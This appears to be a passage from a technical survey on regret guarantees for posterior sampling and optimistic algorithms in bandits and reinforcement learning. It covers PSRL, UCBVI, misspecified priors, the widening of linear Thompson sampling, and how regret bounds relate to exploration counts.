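The sampled MDP lies in the set with the same probability as the true one, because the set depends only on past data. Both are inside with probability at least 1 − 2δ, and failures add at most 2δT = 2 to the regret. When both are inside, the proof compares each with the optimistic value, which turns f into 2f. PSRL never builds the set, so the argument works even for a set that no computer could search.

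Osband and colleagues had already used this approach with the confidence sets of UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm from 2010, and obtained a regret bound of order S√(AH³n) for any prior. The bound is larger than necessary by a factor of √S because the sets allow for errors in all S next-state probabilities at once, while the regret depends only on the average value of the next state.

An example from Osband and Van Roy shows the waste. A start state leads with equal probability to one of many states, half of which give a reward of 1 and half a reward of 0. The average of past rewards soon gives an accurate estimate of the start state's value. But a confidence set with a separate margin for each state lets the optimistic algorithm assume the most favorable case for every state at once, so its overestimate grows with the number of states. Osband and Van Roy argued that an optimistic algorithm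 as efficient as PSRL would probably require too much computation.

### Why the best optimistic proof does not transfer

That prediction soon failed, at least for rates, meaning how a bound grows when constants and logarithms are ignored. Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced UCBVI, or upper confidence bound value iteration. Its regret is of order √(SAH²n) once n is large, the best possible rate when the rules are the same at every step, and it costs about as much to compute as solving one known MDP. Before each episode it does the following:

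1. Estimate the next-state probabilities from the observed frequencies.
2. Working backwards from the last step, give each state and action a value: its reward, plus the average value of the next state under the estimates, plus a bonus for uncertainty.
3. Cap this value at H and at the value from the previous episode. During the episode, take the action with the highest value in each state.

UCBVI avoids the factor of √S by putting its confidence bounds on values instead of transition probabilities. The true optimal values are unknown but fixed, so their average over N observed next states has an error of order 1/√N, however many states there are.

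The same feature prevents the proof from carrying over to PSRL. Goo and Hong (2026) explain in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* that UCBVI's optimistic values need not be the optimal values of any single MDP in a confidence set. The bonuses act like extra rewards that exist in no plausible MDP, and the cap can keep a value from episode 40 for one state and from episode 90 for its neighbour. So there is no set that could contain both the true and the sampled MDP. UCBVI's proof also bounds the overestimation in its values only for the policy that chooses the highest-valued actions, and PSRL follows a different policy.

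The regret analysis of posterior sampling can use any confidence bounds in a bandit problem, but in reinforcement learning it can use only bounds that come with sets of MDPs. The best optimistic algorithm does not use such sets.

### Proving the best rate for plain PSRL

Osband and Van Roy removed the factor of √S directly, but only for independent Dirichlet priors. (A Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes.) Independence means that data from one state and action provide no information about the transitions from another. This excludes, for example, a robot whose prior assumes that the same unknown friction affects it everywhere.

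They also conjectured that PSRL achieves the best possible rate, and tested this on chains of up to 100 states in which only a policy of always moving right earns a reward. Learning time grew with chain length almost exactly as the conjecture implies. The test covered a single family of problems, though a deliberately hard one that was not drawn from the prior.

Proofs based on the information ratio did not settle the conjecture either. Goo and Hong report that a 2022 proof contained an error, and that the corrected 2023 version needs extra assumptions and an initial period whose length depends on the prior. They also show that the ratio and the entropy can reach their worst cases under different priors. If many states share one unknown best action, the entropy is low because there is little to learn, but the ratio is high because each trial gives little information. The reverse holds if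 each state has its own best action out of two. Multiplying the two worst cases therefore gives a bound that is too large for both priors.

Goo and Hong's theorem covers unmodified PSRL under every prior, including priors that link states, steps and rewards, provided that the system samples and plans exactly:

$$\mathrm{Bayes}\le C\sqrt{SAH^3n\,\beta L}+C\,S^2AH^2\,\beta L,\qquad \beta=\ln(c_0S^2AHn^2),\quad L=2+\ln n.$$

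The first term has the minimax rate, meaning no algorithm can have a lower rate in the worst case. The same formula can be optimal in one setting but not in another, because an algorithm has H times as much to learn when the rules change from step to step.

| Bound for plain PSRL | Priors | Rules | Leading rate | Best possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues | any | same at every step | S√(AH³n) | √(SAH²n) |
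| Osband and Van Roy | independent Dirichlet | same at every step | √(SAH³n) | √(SAH²n) |
| Goo and Hong | any | same at every step | √(SAH²n) | √(SAH²n) |
| Goo and Hong | any | may change by step | √(SAH³n) | √(SAH³n) |

### The empirical reference

The obstacle was the transition error (P_k − P⋆)V_k, where V_k is the sampled MDP's next-state values. P_k and V_k come from the same draw, which depends on the data, so the usual inequality for averages doesn't apply because it requires values fixed in advance. A bound that holds for all possible values at once introduces the extra factor of √S, about 4.5 for 20 states.

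Goo and Hong insert the observed next-state frequencies p̂ between the two sets of probabilities:

$$(P_k-P^{\star})V_k=\underbrace{(P_k-\hat p)V_k}_{\text{sampled MDP's error}}+\underbrace{(\hat p-P^{\star})V^{\star}}_{\text{true MDP's error}}+\underbrace{(\hat p-P^{\star})(V_k-V^{\star})}_{\text{mismatch}}.$$

In the two-step example, suppose the system has reached the good state in 60% of its past episodes. The sampled MDP's error is (0.7 − 0.6) × 0.8 = 0.08, the true MDP's error is (0.6 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.10, and the mismatch is (0.6 − 0.5) × (0.8 − 1) = −0.02. They add up to the earlier 0.16.

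The true MDP's error involves fixed values, so the usual inequality applies. For the sampled MDP's error, Goo and Hong define a test that a candidate MDP passes if its transition probabilities correctly predict the average of its own optimal values over the observed next states. The true MDP passes with high probability. The test uses only the candidate and past data, so by the matching argument the sampled MDP passes with the same probability as the true one. This argument needs no assumption about the form of the prior.

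Bounding the mismatch still requires a bound that holds for all values at once, which adds a factor from the number of states. But the mismatch is a product of two errors, and both shrink as the system learns. Goo and Hong prove that the variance of V_k − V⋆, summed over an episode, is at most 2H times the sum of that episode's one-step errors and its regret. The total error x then satisfies x ≤ a + √(bx), which implies x ≤ 2a + b. The extra factor from the number of states appears in b, which grows only logarithmically with n and produces the S²AH² term.

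A related argument, also used in UCBVI's proof, keeps the dependence on H low. The variances of the next-state values over an episode add up to order H² rather than H³, apart from terms that shrink with learning.

### Why a rate is not yet a number

A system with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 steps per episode, with rewards between 0 and 1, can lose at most 10 per episode. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term of Goo and Hong's bound after n episodes is √(100,000n), which exceeds the largest possible loss until episode 1,000. The additive term, S²AH², is 200,000, equal to the largest possible loss over 20,000 episodes. The sum of the two terms falls below the largest possible loss only after 25,000 episodes, so the bound is uninformative until then.

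The logarithms raise the threshold from 25,000 to about 20 million episodes with C and c₀ both set to 1, and to about 435 million with C = 10. The right figure is unknown because the paper specifies C only as a universal constant whose value can change from line to line. The theorem therefore gives only a rate. To get a number that could go into a certificate, someone would have to go through the proof again and track every constant.

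Goo and Hong's second theorem shows how much the logarithmic factors omitted from a rate can matter. It covers MDPs whose transition probabilities depend on known features and d unknown weights per step, and its rate is d√(H³n), which does not depend on the number of states. For d = H = 10, this rate also becomes informative after 1,000 episodes. But the full bound includes the fourth power of a logarithm, so it becomes informative only after about 10¹⁶ episodes, even with all unspecified constants and the limit on the size of the weights set to 1.

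*A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) tracks the constants for two versions of UCBVI, one with a simple bonus and one whose bonus depends on the variance of next-state values. The two older PSRL papers also state explicit constants. The table applies these bounds to the same system, whose rules don't change from step to step.

| Bound with explicit constants | What it covers | Episodes before it says anything |
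|---|---|---|
| PSRL (Osband and Van Roy) | average over an independent Dirichlet prior | 2.3 million |
| PSRL (Osband and colleagues) | average over any prior | 14 million |
| UCBVI, simple bonus (Drago and colleagues) | each environment, probability 0.99 | 1.3 billion |
| UCBVI, variance bonus (Drago and colleagues) | each environment, probability 0.99 | 61 billion |

The variance bonus has the better rate but the later threshold, because its bound includes an additive term of 616e·H²S²A times the square of a logarithm. Yet when Drago and colleagues tested both bonuses on random problems with three states and three actions, the variance bonus did far better. The simple bonus's regret only began to level off in runs of a million episodes. A certificate based on these bounds would therefore rank the worse algorithm higher for a very long time.

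PSRL's measured regret is also far below its bound. In RiverSwim, a standard test in which the system must swim against a current through six states, Osband and colleagues measured an average regret of 69 over 10,000 steps. Their bound is about 318,000, which exceeds the maximum possible regret of 10,000.

Even explicit constants need checking. Drago and colleagues report that the original UCBVI analysis omits a factor of e. The last summation in Osband and colleagues' proof omits a factor of 2, since the integral of x^(−1/2) from 0 to N is 2√N, not √N. Correcting this raises their threshold from 14 million to about 55 million episodes. These errors don't affect the rate, but either one would make a certificate false.

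### Q-learning and shortest paths

Q-learning, a method behind many deep reinforcement-learning systems, keeps no model of the environment. It stores an estimate, called a Q-value, for each step, state and action. It updates each Q-value by moving it towards a target that combines the reward just received with the current estimate for the next state.

*Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati, 2025) puts a Gaussian distribution around each Q-value estimate and samples from it. The matching argument fails here because the Gaussian is not the true distribution of the Q-value given the data. The target is also a biased observation, since it depends on estimates that are themselves wrong. The method therefore needs its own proof, which has to control how these errors build up from step to step.

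The proof also required changes to the algorithm. Agrawal and colleagues give new data more weight than a plain average would, and they compute the target differently from the natural version. Their experiments use the natural version, so the guarantee does not quite apply to the algorithm they tested. The regret bound is of order H²√(SAT), a factor of H above the lower bound. In the system with 20 states, this factor alone raises the threshold from 1,000 to 100,000 episodes.

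The constants matter more here than for PSRL because they are part of the algorithm. After N visits, the analysed version draws with variance 64H³/(N + 1). For H = 10, the system chooses almost at random until it has tried an action about 640 times in the same state and step, because until then the standard deviation of a draw exceeds the whole range of possible values.

Stochastic shortest-path problems, in which the system has to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost, cause a different difficulty because an episode ends only when the system reaches the goal. A policy that is optimal in the sampled MDP may never reach the goal in the real one, so the system can't safely keep one draw until the episode ends. The proof also has no fixed last step to work backwards from, as it would with a finite horizon. An earlier version of PSRL for these problems draws again when the number of visits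 to some state-action pair has doubled, but its regret bound still has an extra factor of √S.

In November 2026, Xu, Wei and Chen's *OPSRL-SSP* removed this factor with a modified sampler. The sampler adds an imaginary state that is better than the goal and gives every action some chance of leading there. For each state and action, it draws several candidates from a widened posterior and plans with the most favourable one. The number of candidates grows with the logarithm of time. These changes make the plan optimistic with high probability, so the proof can use optimism instead of the matching argument.

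The leading term of the resulting bound is of order B√(SAn), which is the best possible rate. Here B is an upper limit on the expected cost of the optimal policy, and the algorithm needs it as an input because it sets the value of the imaginary state. Xu and colleagues' proof does not cover a single draw from the unmodified posterior, and Goo and Hong's theorem requires a fixed number of steps per episode.

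## Does a guarantee averaged over a prior hold in the one environment a system meets?

A guarantee averaged over a prior doesn't necessarily hold in the one environment a system meets. A Bayesian regret bound limits the average regret across environments, so a system can have high regret in an improbable environment without raising that average much. The matching argument can't bound regret in each environment, because it holds only on average over environments drawn from the prior.

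### What an average leaves open

Regret is never negative, so Markov's inequality gives a weak guarantee for individual environments. If the Bayesian regret is at most g, then the environments with a regret of Mg or more have a combined prior probability of at most 1/M. For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the information-ratio bound on Bayesian regret is 339, so environments with a regret of 3,390 or more have a combined prior probability of at most 0.1. Lowering this probability to 0.01 raises the threshold to 33,900, which is useless because regret cannot exceed 10,000. Over 1,000,000 rounds, the 0.01 threshold is 339,000, or 0.34 per round.

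Russo and Van Roy use this argument to show that a rate for Bayesian regret also holds for regret in all but a small share of environments. But the prior determines the size of that share. In such a certificate, "with probability 0.99" would mean that the prior assigns probability 0.99 to the environments in which the claim is true, so an overseer who doubts the prior has no reason to accept the number.

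If the prior gives an environment probability p, the regret there is at most the Bayesian regret divided by p. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, improved this bound for two actions and two candidate environments. They showed that posterior sampling's regret in the true environment is at most of order √(T/p) when p is small and √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1, and constructed problems showing that neither rate can be improved. In their hard case for small p, action 1 has mean reward ½ + Δ in the true environment and ½ − Δ in the other, while action 2 has mean reward ½ in both. Only action 1 provides evidence about which environment is true, and posterior sampling takes it with probability equal to the current posterior probability of the true environment. With p = 0.01, the system initially collects this evidence in about one round in a hundred.

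The proof relies on the fact that one divided by the posterior probability of the true environment stays constant on average. The chance that this probability ever falls from p to some lower value B is therefore at most B/p. For example, a system that starts with 0.5 on the truth has at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 0.005, so bad luck alone rarely misleads it for long. The bound weakens as p gets smaller. With a continuous prior, such as the uniform one in the ten-action example, p is zero for every environment, so B/p is undefined and the argument gives no bound.

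### When the prior is wrong

Suppose that environments do come from some distribution, but not from the one that the algorithm assumes. Russo and Van Roy's bound for this case multiplies the Bayesian regret by the largest ratio between the two:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\text{true}}\left[\mathrm{Regret}(T,\theta)\right]\le\max_{\theta}\frac{\text{true}(\theta)}{\text{assumed}(\theta)}\cdot\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\text{assumed}}\left[\mathrm{Regret}(T,\theta)\right].$$

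The ratio is infinite if the assumed prior rules out something that can happen, and it can be huge even for a prior that looks harmless. If the algorithm assumes that the average rewards of ten actions are uniform between 0 and 1, and they are really uniform between 0.4 and 0.6, the ratio is 5 for each action and 5¹⁰, or almost 10 million, for all ten together.

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, measure the error in a prior by its total variation distance ε from the right prior. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any set of environments. Over T rounds, posterior sampling with the wrong prior earns at most 2T²εB less than with the right one, where B is the range of average rewards. The proof compares the two versions round by round. Their action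 probabilities differ by at most 2ε on average in each round, so the chance that they ever act differently is at most 2Tε, and acting differently can reduce the total reward by at most TB.

No system can lose more than TB, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2T), which is 0.0005 for T = 1,000. Two normal distributions with the same spread are that far apart when their means differ by about 0.00125 standard deviations, and nobody knows a prior that precisely. Simchowitz and colleagues had much shorter tasks in mind, such as a website that can make only a few recommendations before a visitor leaves. With ten recommendations, the limit on ε is 0.05.

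The 2T²εB bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor in general, but the examples that prove this have far more actions than rounds. With few actions, a simpler argument gives a tighter bound. The regret of any fixed algorithm lies between 0 and TB in every environment, so changing the distribution of environments by ε changes the algorithm's average regret by at most εTB. With ten actions, 1,000 rounds and B = 1, the information-ratio bound under the assumed prior is 107. If the prior is wrong by ε = 0.1, εTB adds 100 to that bound, for a total of 207, whereas 2T²εB would add 200,000.

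Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, prove a bound of this additive kind for posterior sampling. Their penalty per round is √(A·KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the assumed prior for an action from the true one. This penalty is constant in T, and they give an example in which the harm from a wrong prior persists.

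In a two-action version of their example, the safe action is known to pay off with probability ½, and the risky action pays off with probability ¾ or ¼, each equally likely. But the algorithm's prior gives the ¾ version a probability of only 1/T², which is one in 100 million for T = 10,000. Posterior sampling takes the risky action only when it draws that version, so the chance that it tries the action even once in 10,000 rounds is at most 0.0001. In the half of environments where the risky action is better, it therefore loses 0.25 in practically every round, or about 2,500 in total. Averaged over all environments, the loss is about 0.125 per round. The simple additive argument is almost exact here, because the priors are 0.5 apart and no environment allows a loss of more than 0.25 per round, so the error in the prior can add at most 0.125. The KL-based penalty is 2.06 per round, which exceeds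 any possible loss.

More data would correct the mistake, but the system never collects it. UCB1 would, because it uses no prior and never permanently rules out an action.

This example is consistent with the theorems that posterior sampling's average regret per round goes to zero in any fixed environment to which the prior gives some probability. Cai and colleagues explain that those theorems fix the environment and the prior and then let T grow, whereas here the prior becomes more extreme as T grows. With the prior fixed at one in 100 million, the system would eventually try the risky action, but only after about 100 million rounds on average, so it probably wouldn't try it in a run of 10,000.

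### Optimism with constant probability

A guarantee that holds in each environment needs a proof that doesn't average over the prior. For actions with unrelated rewards, researchers had such proofs by 2013, with regret bounds comparable to those of UCB algorithms. These bounds cover posterior sampling with a uniform prior in the ten-action example, whatever the ten averages are. Such proofs are harder to find when actions share unknown parameters.

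*Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) treats the linear case, where an action's average reward is a weighted sum of its d features. The algorithm draws the weights from a normal distribution that is centered on the current estimate and much wider than the ordinary posterior. The uncertainty about action a, written s_a, shrinks as the data accumulate. The proof uses a factor g large enough that, with high probability, every action's drawn value is within g·s_a of its true average.

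1. Call an action saturated if its gap is larger than g·s_a. The system already knows enough about such an action to tell it from the best one. The best action itself has no gap, so it is unsaturated.
2. The drawn value of a saturated action is at most its true average plus g·s_a, which is less than μ⋆, the true average of the best action.
3. Because the distribution is wide, the drawn value of the best action exceeds μ⋆ with at least some constant probability. Whenever this happens, no saturated action can have the highest draw. The system takes an unsaturated action, loses at most g·s_a and learns about it.
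4. In the other rounds, the loss is at most g times the uncertainty about the chosen action plus 2g times the smallest uncertainty among the unsaturated actions. Since the system takes an unsaturated action with constant probability, that smallest uncertainty is at most a constant times the average uncertainty about the chosen action.

So the total regret is at most a constant times g times the sum of the chosen actions' uncertainties, which grows like √(dT) up to logarithmic factors. UCB algorithms are optimistic in every round in which their bounds hold. Here, optimism in a fixed share of rounds is enough, because a system that is only sometimes optimistic still keeps making progress.

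With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is of order d^{3/2}√T, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The normal distributions are used only to define the algorithm. The actual rewards can follow any distribution with a similarly small chance of extreme values, as long as their averages are linear in the features.

The same idea works when actions change the situation. *Thompson Sampling Achieves $\tilde O(\sqrt{T})$ Regret in Linear Quadratic Control* (2022) studies a controller that steers a linear process at a quadratic cost. The paper proves that after an initial phase, the controller's draws are optimistic with a probability of at least about 0.16, which is the chance that a normal variable exceeds its mean by at least one standard deviation.

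### What happens without the widening

Agrawal and Goyal's algorithm samples from a wider distribution than ordinary posterior sampling does. For d = 10, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, their formula √(9d ln(T/δ)) makes the standard deviation of the draws about 35 times as large. In *On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling*, Hamidi and Bayati (2020) showed that, in general, a better proof can't remove the need for this widening. Without it, the system can keep losing at a constant rate for a number of rounds that is exponential in d.

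The simplest construction has three fixed actions and 3d unknown weights. The algorithm's prior gives each weight a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the true mean is μ. Action 0 always has an average reward of 0. The average reward of action A′ is minus the sum of the first d weights, divided by √d. For action A, it is the sum of the other 2d weights minus the sum of the first d, all divided by √d. Averaged over the weights, these rewards are therefore −μ√d for A′ and +μ√d for A.

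If d = 400 and μ = 0.5, A′ is worth about −10 and A about +10. In the first round, the system takes A′ with probability ¼ and typically receives a reward near −10. This raises its estimates of the first 400 weights, which lowers its estimates for both A and A′ to about −5. Action 0 now looks best. Its reward contains no information about the weights, so the posterior stays the same until a draw happens to make A look good.

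| Weights (3d) | Estimate for A | Standard deviation of a draw | Chance of taking A in a round | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | −5 | 1.58 | 0.0008 | about 1,300 rounds |
| 4,800 | −10 | 1.58 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 8 billion rounds |

During the wait the system loses about 10 per round in the smaller case and 20 in the larger. If its draws were √1,200 (about 35) times as wide, the chance of taking A in the smaller case would be about 0.41.

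The table also shows that the failure becomes severe only in many dimensions. Still, an ordinary error in the prior, a wrong mean, was enough to cause it, and Hamidi and Bayati obtain a similar failure with a wrong noise variance. They also point out that someone who knows more about the environment than the system does, such as a competitor on the same marketplace, could deliberately offer it choices that trap it.

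The factor √d comes from geometry. The error in the estimated weights is a d-dimensional vector about √d standard deviations long. If the best action points in the direction of the error, its value is underestimated by √d standard deviations. A random draw also moves about √d standard deviations in total, but in a random direction, so it moves only about one standard deviation in the direction of the best action. For d = 100, it would have to move ten standard deviations in that direction to offset the underestimate, which has a probability of about 10⁻²³. Widening the draws by a factor of √d raises this probability to 0.16. With a correct prior and noise model, the error also points in a random direction, and no widening is necessary.

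The repair weakens the guarantee by a factor of √d, from d√T to d^{3/2}√T, and it also reduces reward in ordinary problems. In simulations with 50 features and 100 new actions per round, Hamidi and Bayati found that the widened algorithm lost far more reward than the ordinary one. A compromise that widens the draws only five-fold, as long as the uncertainty is similar in all directions, performed nearly as well as the ordinary algorithm. They prove that widening by a constant factor is enough if the uncertainty is similar in all directions and the best action points in a sufficiently random direction. An auditor would have to check both conditions, and the second depends on the best action, which nobody can identify for certain.

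Once the posterior is widened, a single proof again covers both methods, this time in each fixed environment. *Toward Better Use of Data in Linear Bandits*, also by Hamidi and Bayati (2020), puts a UCB algorithm and widened posterior sampling into one family. It bounds their regret by showing that the squared loss in a round is at most a fixed multiple of the uncertainty about the chosen action. The proof treats a fixed environment as a prior with all its probability on one point, and the algorithm doesn't need to know that point.

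### Worst-case results of 2025 and 2026

Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025), in *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, found conditions under which ordinary posterior sampling needs no widening. They assume that the available actions form a smooth, rounded set around zero, such as all vectors of length at most 1. Their regret bound is then of order d√T ln T in each environment, the first such bound with the best possible dependence on d for a linear problem with shared parameters.

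The proof does not rely on optimism. On a rounded set of actions, a small change in the drawn weights always changes the chosen action slightly, so the system's random draws keep varying the directions it tries. Draws that are not optimistic therefore provide information too, which the older proofs did not use. The traps in Hamidi and Bayati's examples can't occur, because they depend on an action that the system can repeat without learning anything. However, requiring a rounded set excludes every finite list of actions, and with it most recommendation and testing problems. The bound's constant is also unspecified.

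For other sets of actions, the extra factor of √d seems likely to remain. Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, interpret the widening as discounting data. Raising the likelihood of the data to a power α below 1 makes each observation count as a fraction α of an observation. With α = 1/d, a system with ten features needs ten observations to learn what it would normally learn from one. The resulting regret bound is of order d^{3/2}√T ln T and covers many more priors and reward distributions than the earlier proofs did. Jaiswal and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order d^{3/2}√T for this choice of α, so the extra √d reflects how the widened algorithm performs in hard cases, not a weakness of the proof. Without the discount, their upper bound grows exponentially with d.

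For actions with unrelated rewards, *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) shows that adding optimism to posterior sampling can also make exploration more predictable in a fixed environment. The number of times the algorithm takes each inferior action, divided by a scale that depends on the algorithm and on T, converges to 2/Δ_a². This result applies to large T, and using it requires knowing the gap Δ_a.

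### When a Bayesian guarantee is enough

Worst-case guarantees ignore what an operator already knows, which can lower the regret bound substantially. Suppose a news site has 1,000 articles and 10,000 rounds, and judging by the headlines, only 20 articles have more than a one-in-10,000 chance of being the best. The information-ratio bound on regret is about 5,900 if it ignores the headlines. Cai and colleagues prove a version that counts mainly the plausible actions, and it gives about 1,800. Posterior sampling achieves this improvement by rarely trying articles that are very unlikely to be the best under the prior. It missed the good risky action for the same reason, so an operator can't get the benefit of a strong prior without this risk.

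Whether the risk is acceptable depends on where the prior comes from. A site that runs the algorithm on thousands of separate groups of articles faces a distribution of environments, and its average loss will be close to the Bayesian regret if the prior describes that distribution well. The site can also estimate the prior from earlier groups, but this takes a lot of data. With A actions and Beta priors, the number of earlier tasks that Simchowitz and colleagues require to estimate the prior to within a distance ε grows like A² ln A/ε². For ten actions and ε = 0.01, that is more than two million tasks even if the unspecified constant is 1. A system installed once, in a setting with no close precedents, has no such distribution to draw on, so its prior is only an opinion about the one environment it will meet.

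In some problems, the regret averaged over the prior equals the worst-case regret. Russo and Van Roy's example is a linear problem in which the weight vector has a known length, all its directions are equally likely, and the actions are all vectors of length at most 1. Rotating the problem doesn't affect posterior sampling's regret, so the regret is the same whichever direction the weight vector points. They add that anyone who wants a good worst-case guarantee from a Bayesian method should give more weight to the environments in which learning is hardest, rather than choose a uniform prior by default. Abeille and colleagues' theorem covers the same set of actions without assuming that the length is known exactly, and in that setting the worst-case rate is at most a factor of ln T above the Bayesian rate.

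## How much exploration does a regret bound imply?

Even a regret bound that holds in the particular environment where a system is deployed limits exploration only indirectly. Regret is the sum of each action's gap times the expected number of times the system chooses it, so we need to know the gaps to work out what a regret bound implies about how often the system tries an action. If two actions are equally good, regret is the same however the system divides its rounds between them.

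### A ceiling on inferior choices

No term in the sum is negative, so if the regret is at most B, no single term can exceed B:

$$\sum_{a}\Delta_a\,\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)\mid\theta]\le B\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)\mid\theta]\le\frac{B}{\Delta_a}\ \text{ for every inferior action }a.$$

With gaps of 0.1, as in the ten-action example, the expected number of inferior choices is exactly ten times the regret.

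The general bound from the confidence-interval proof is about 116,600 for T = 1,000,000. For posterior sampling, it limits only the average regret over a prior. Even if it also held in this fixed environment, dividing it by 0.1 would give 1,166,000 inferior choices, which is more than the number of rounds, so it would not limit how many of the choices were inferior. It would begin to do so only after about 1.4 million rounds.

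A tighter bound would still not measure how often the system explores, meaning how often it takes an action it does not currently rate best. Suppose action 1 is best. A system that is stuck on action 2 after some early luck makes an inferior choice in every round and never explores. If it wrongly rates action 2 highest but sometimes takes action 1, it explores each time without adding regret. The counts of inferior and exploratory choices agree only once the system has identified the best action.

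### A floor from Lai and Robbins

Low regret in one environment doesn't require any exploration, since a system that always takes action 1 has zero regret in the example. But that system does badly wherever another action is best, and Lai and Robbins used this in 1985 to derive a floor. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, give the version for rewards of 0 or 1. It applies to algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T in every environment of the class:

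$$\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)]\ge(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{\ln T}{\mathrm{KL}(\mu_a,\mu^{\star})}\quad\text{for every }\varepsilon>0\text{ and all large enough }T.$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For rewards of 0 or 1 with averages p and q, it equals $p(\ln p-\ln q)+(1-p)\left(\ln(1-p)-\ln(1-q)\right)$.

To see why, suppose the system takes action 2, which averages 0.5, only m times. Now raise that average to just above 0.6, making action 2 the best action. The chance that its m rewards still look like those of the original action is roughly e^(−m·KL(0.5, 0.6)). If they do, the system behaves as before and doesn't take the best action in almost all T rounds. Its regret in the altered environment is therefore at least of order T·e^(−m·KL), which stays below every power of T only if m is at least about ln T/KL.

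Here KL(0.5, 0.6) is 0.0204 and ln 1,000,000 is 13.8, so the lower bound is about 677 choices of each inferior action, or 6,090 for all nine. But the theorem holds only in the limit, so it doesn't guarantee that many choices within a million rounds. An algorithm could take action 1 in each of the first million rounds, without exploring at all, and only then start UCB1. The theorem would still apply, because the algorithm's regret would still grow logarithmically in the long run.

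Kaufmann and colleagues proved that posterior sampling with uniform Beta priors matches the floor in the limit of large T. For any ε > 0, it takes each inferior action at most (1 + ε)(ln T + ln ln T)/KL times on average, plus constants that do not depend on T. In the ten-action example with ε = 0.1, one of these constants alone is about 1,900, almost three times the floor.

For UCB1, Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *UCB Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits*, predict the counts themselves. They compare the algorithm with a noiseless version that keeps the indices of all actions equal. The predicted counts n_a then solve

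$$\mu_a+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n_a}}=\text{the same value for every action},\qquad\sum_a n_a=T.$$

Han and colleagues prove that the real counts stay close to the predicted ones when rewards are normally distributed, so for rewards of 0 or 1 the prediction is an approximation. For a million rounds, it gives about 2,490 choices of each inferior action. For 10,000 rounds it gives about 660, so UCB1 would still make an inferior choice in 59% of rounds. The usual large-T formula, 2 ln T/Δ_a², gives 1,842 for 10,000 rounds, which is impossible because the nine inferior actions would then take up 16,578 rounds. Han and colleagues show that this formula is accurate only if the gaps are well above √(A ln T/T), which at 10,000 rounds is about 0.1, the same as the gaps.

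The table compares the figures for 1,000,000 rounds, treating averages over a prior as if they held in this environment.

| Basis | Regret | Inferior choices | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling, confidence bounds (Russo and Van Roy) | 116,600 | 1,166,000 | no ceiling |
| Ceiling, tighter confidence bounds (Bubeck and Liu) | 44,300 | 443,000 | 44% |
| Ceiling, information ratio (Russo and Van Roy) | 3,390 | 33,900 | 3.4% |
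| Prediction for UCB1 (Han and colleagues) | 2,240 | 22,400 | 2.2% |
| Floor in the limit (Lai and Robbins) | 609 | 6,090 | 0.6% |

All five rows use the gaps, which nobody knows in advance. If the gaps were 0.05 instead of 0.1, the ceilings would double and the floor for each inferior action would rise from 677 to about 2,680. Data can narrow down a gap only if the system has already tried the action often enough. If the data can't rule out a gap of zero, there is no ceiling.

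### Two equally good actions

When all actions have the same average reward, every algorithm has zero regret. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms*, studied how UCB and posterior sampling divide their rounds in this case. They simulated two actions with the same probability of giving a reward of 1, for 10,000 rounds, and repeated the experiment 20,000 times. Under UCB1, the share of rounds going to action 1 formed a bell curve around one half. Under posterior sampling with Beta distributions, that share ranged from almost 0 to almost 1.

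They proved that UCB's split is predictable for gaps of every size. As T grows, the better action's share tends to one half if the gap is well below √(ln T/T), and to 1 if it is well above. In between, for a gap of √(θ ln T/T), UCB1's share λ solves

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\lambda}}-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda}}=\sqrt{\frac{\theta}{2}}.$$

UCB1's regret is largest at the gap where θ ≈ 3.5. With 10,000 rounds, that gap is about 0.057, and by the formula UCB1 takes the better action in about 83% of rounds. If all A actions are equally good and the bonus is large enough, each gets a 1/A share of the rounds.

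But the convergence is very slow. Near the limit, deviations shrink like √(ln ln T/ln T), which is 0.49 at 10,000 rounds and still 0.35 at a trillion. Kalvit and Zeevi suspect this slowness is why some researchers believed UCB's shares don't converge.

For posterior sampling, there are proofs for two extreme cases. If both actions always pay 0, the share of rounds in which the system takes action 1 converges to one half. If both always pay 1, the number of times the system takes action 1 in T rounds is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to T, so the share's distribution converges to uniform on [0, 1] as T grows.

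The explanation lies in the Beta distributions. After n₁ trials of action 1 and n₂ of action 2, the chance that the system takes action 1 next is

$$\frac{n_2+1}{n_1+n_2+2}\ \text{ if both always pay 0},\qquad\frac{n_1+1}{n_1+n_2+2}\ \text{ if both always pay 1}.$$

Suppose the system has taken action 1 eight times and action 2 never, so its draws for action 2 are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If every reward was 0, the system takes action 1 again with probability 0.1, which tends to even out how often each action has been taken. If every reward was 1, it takes action 1 again with probability 0.9, so the early imbalance tends to persist.

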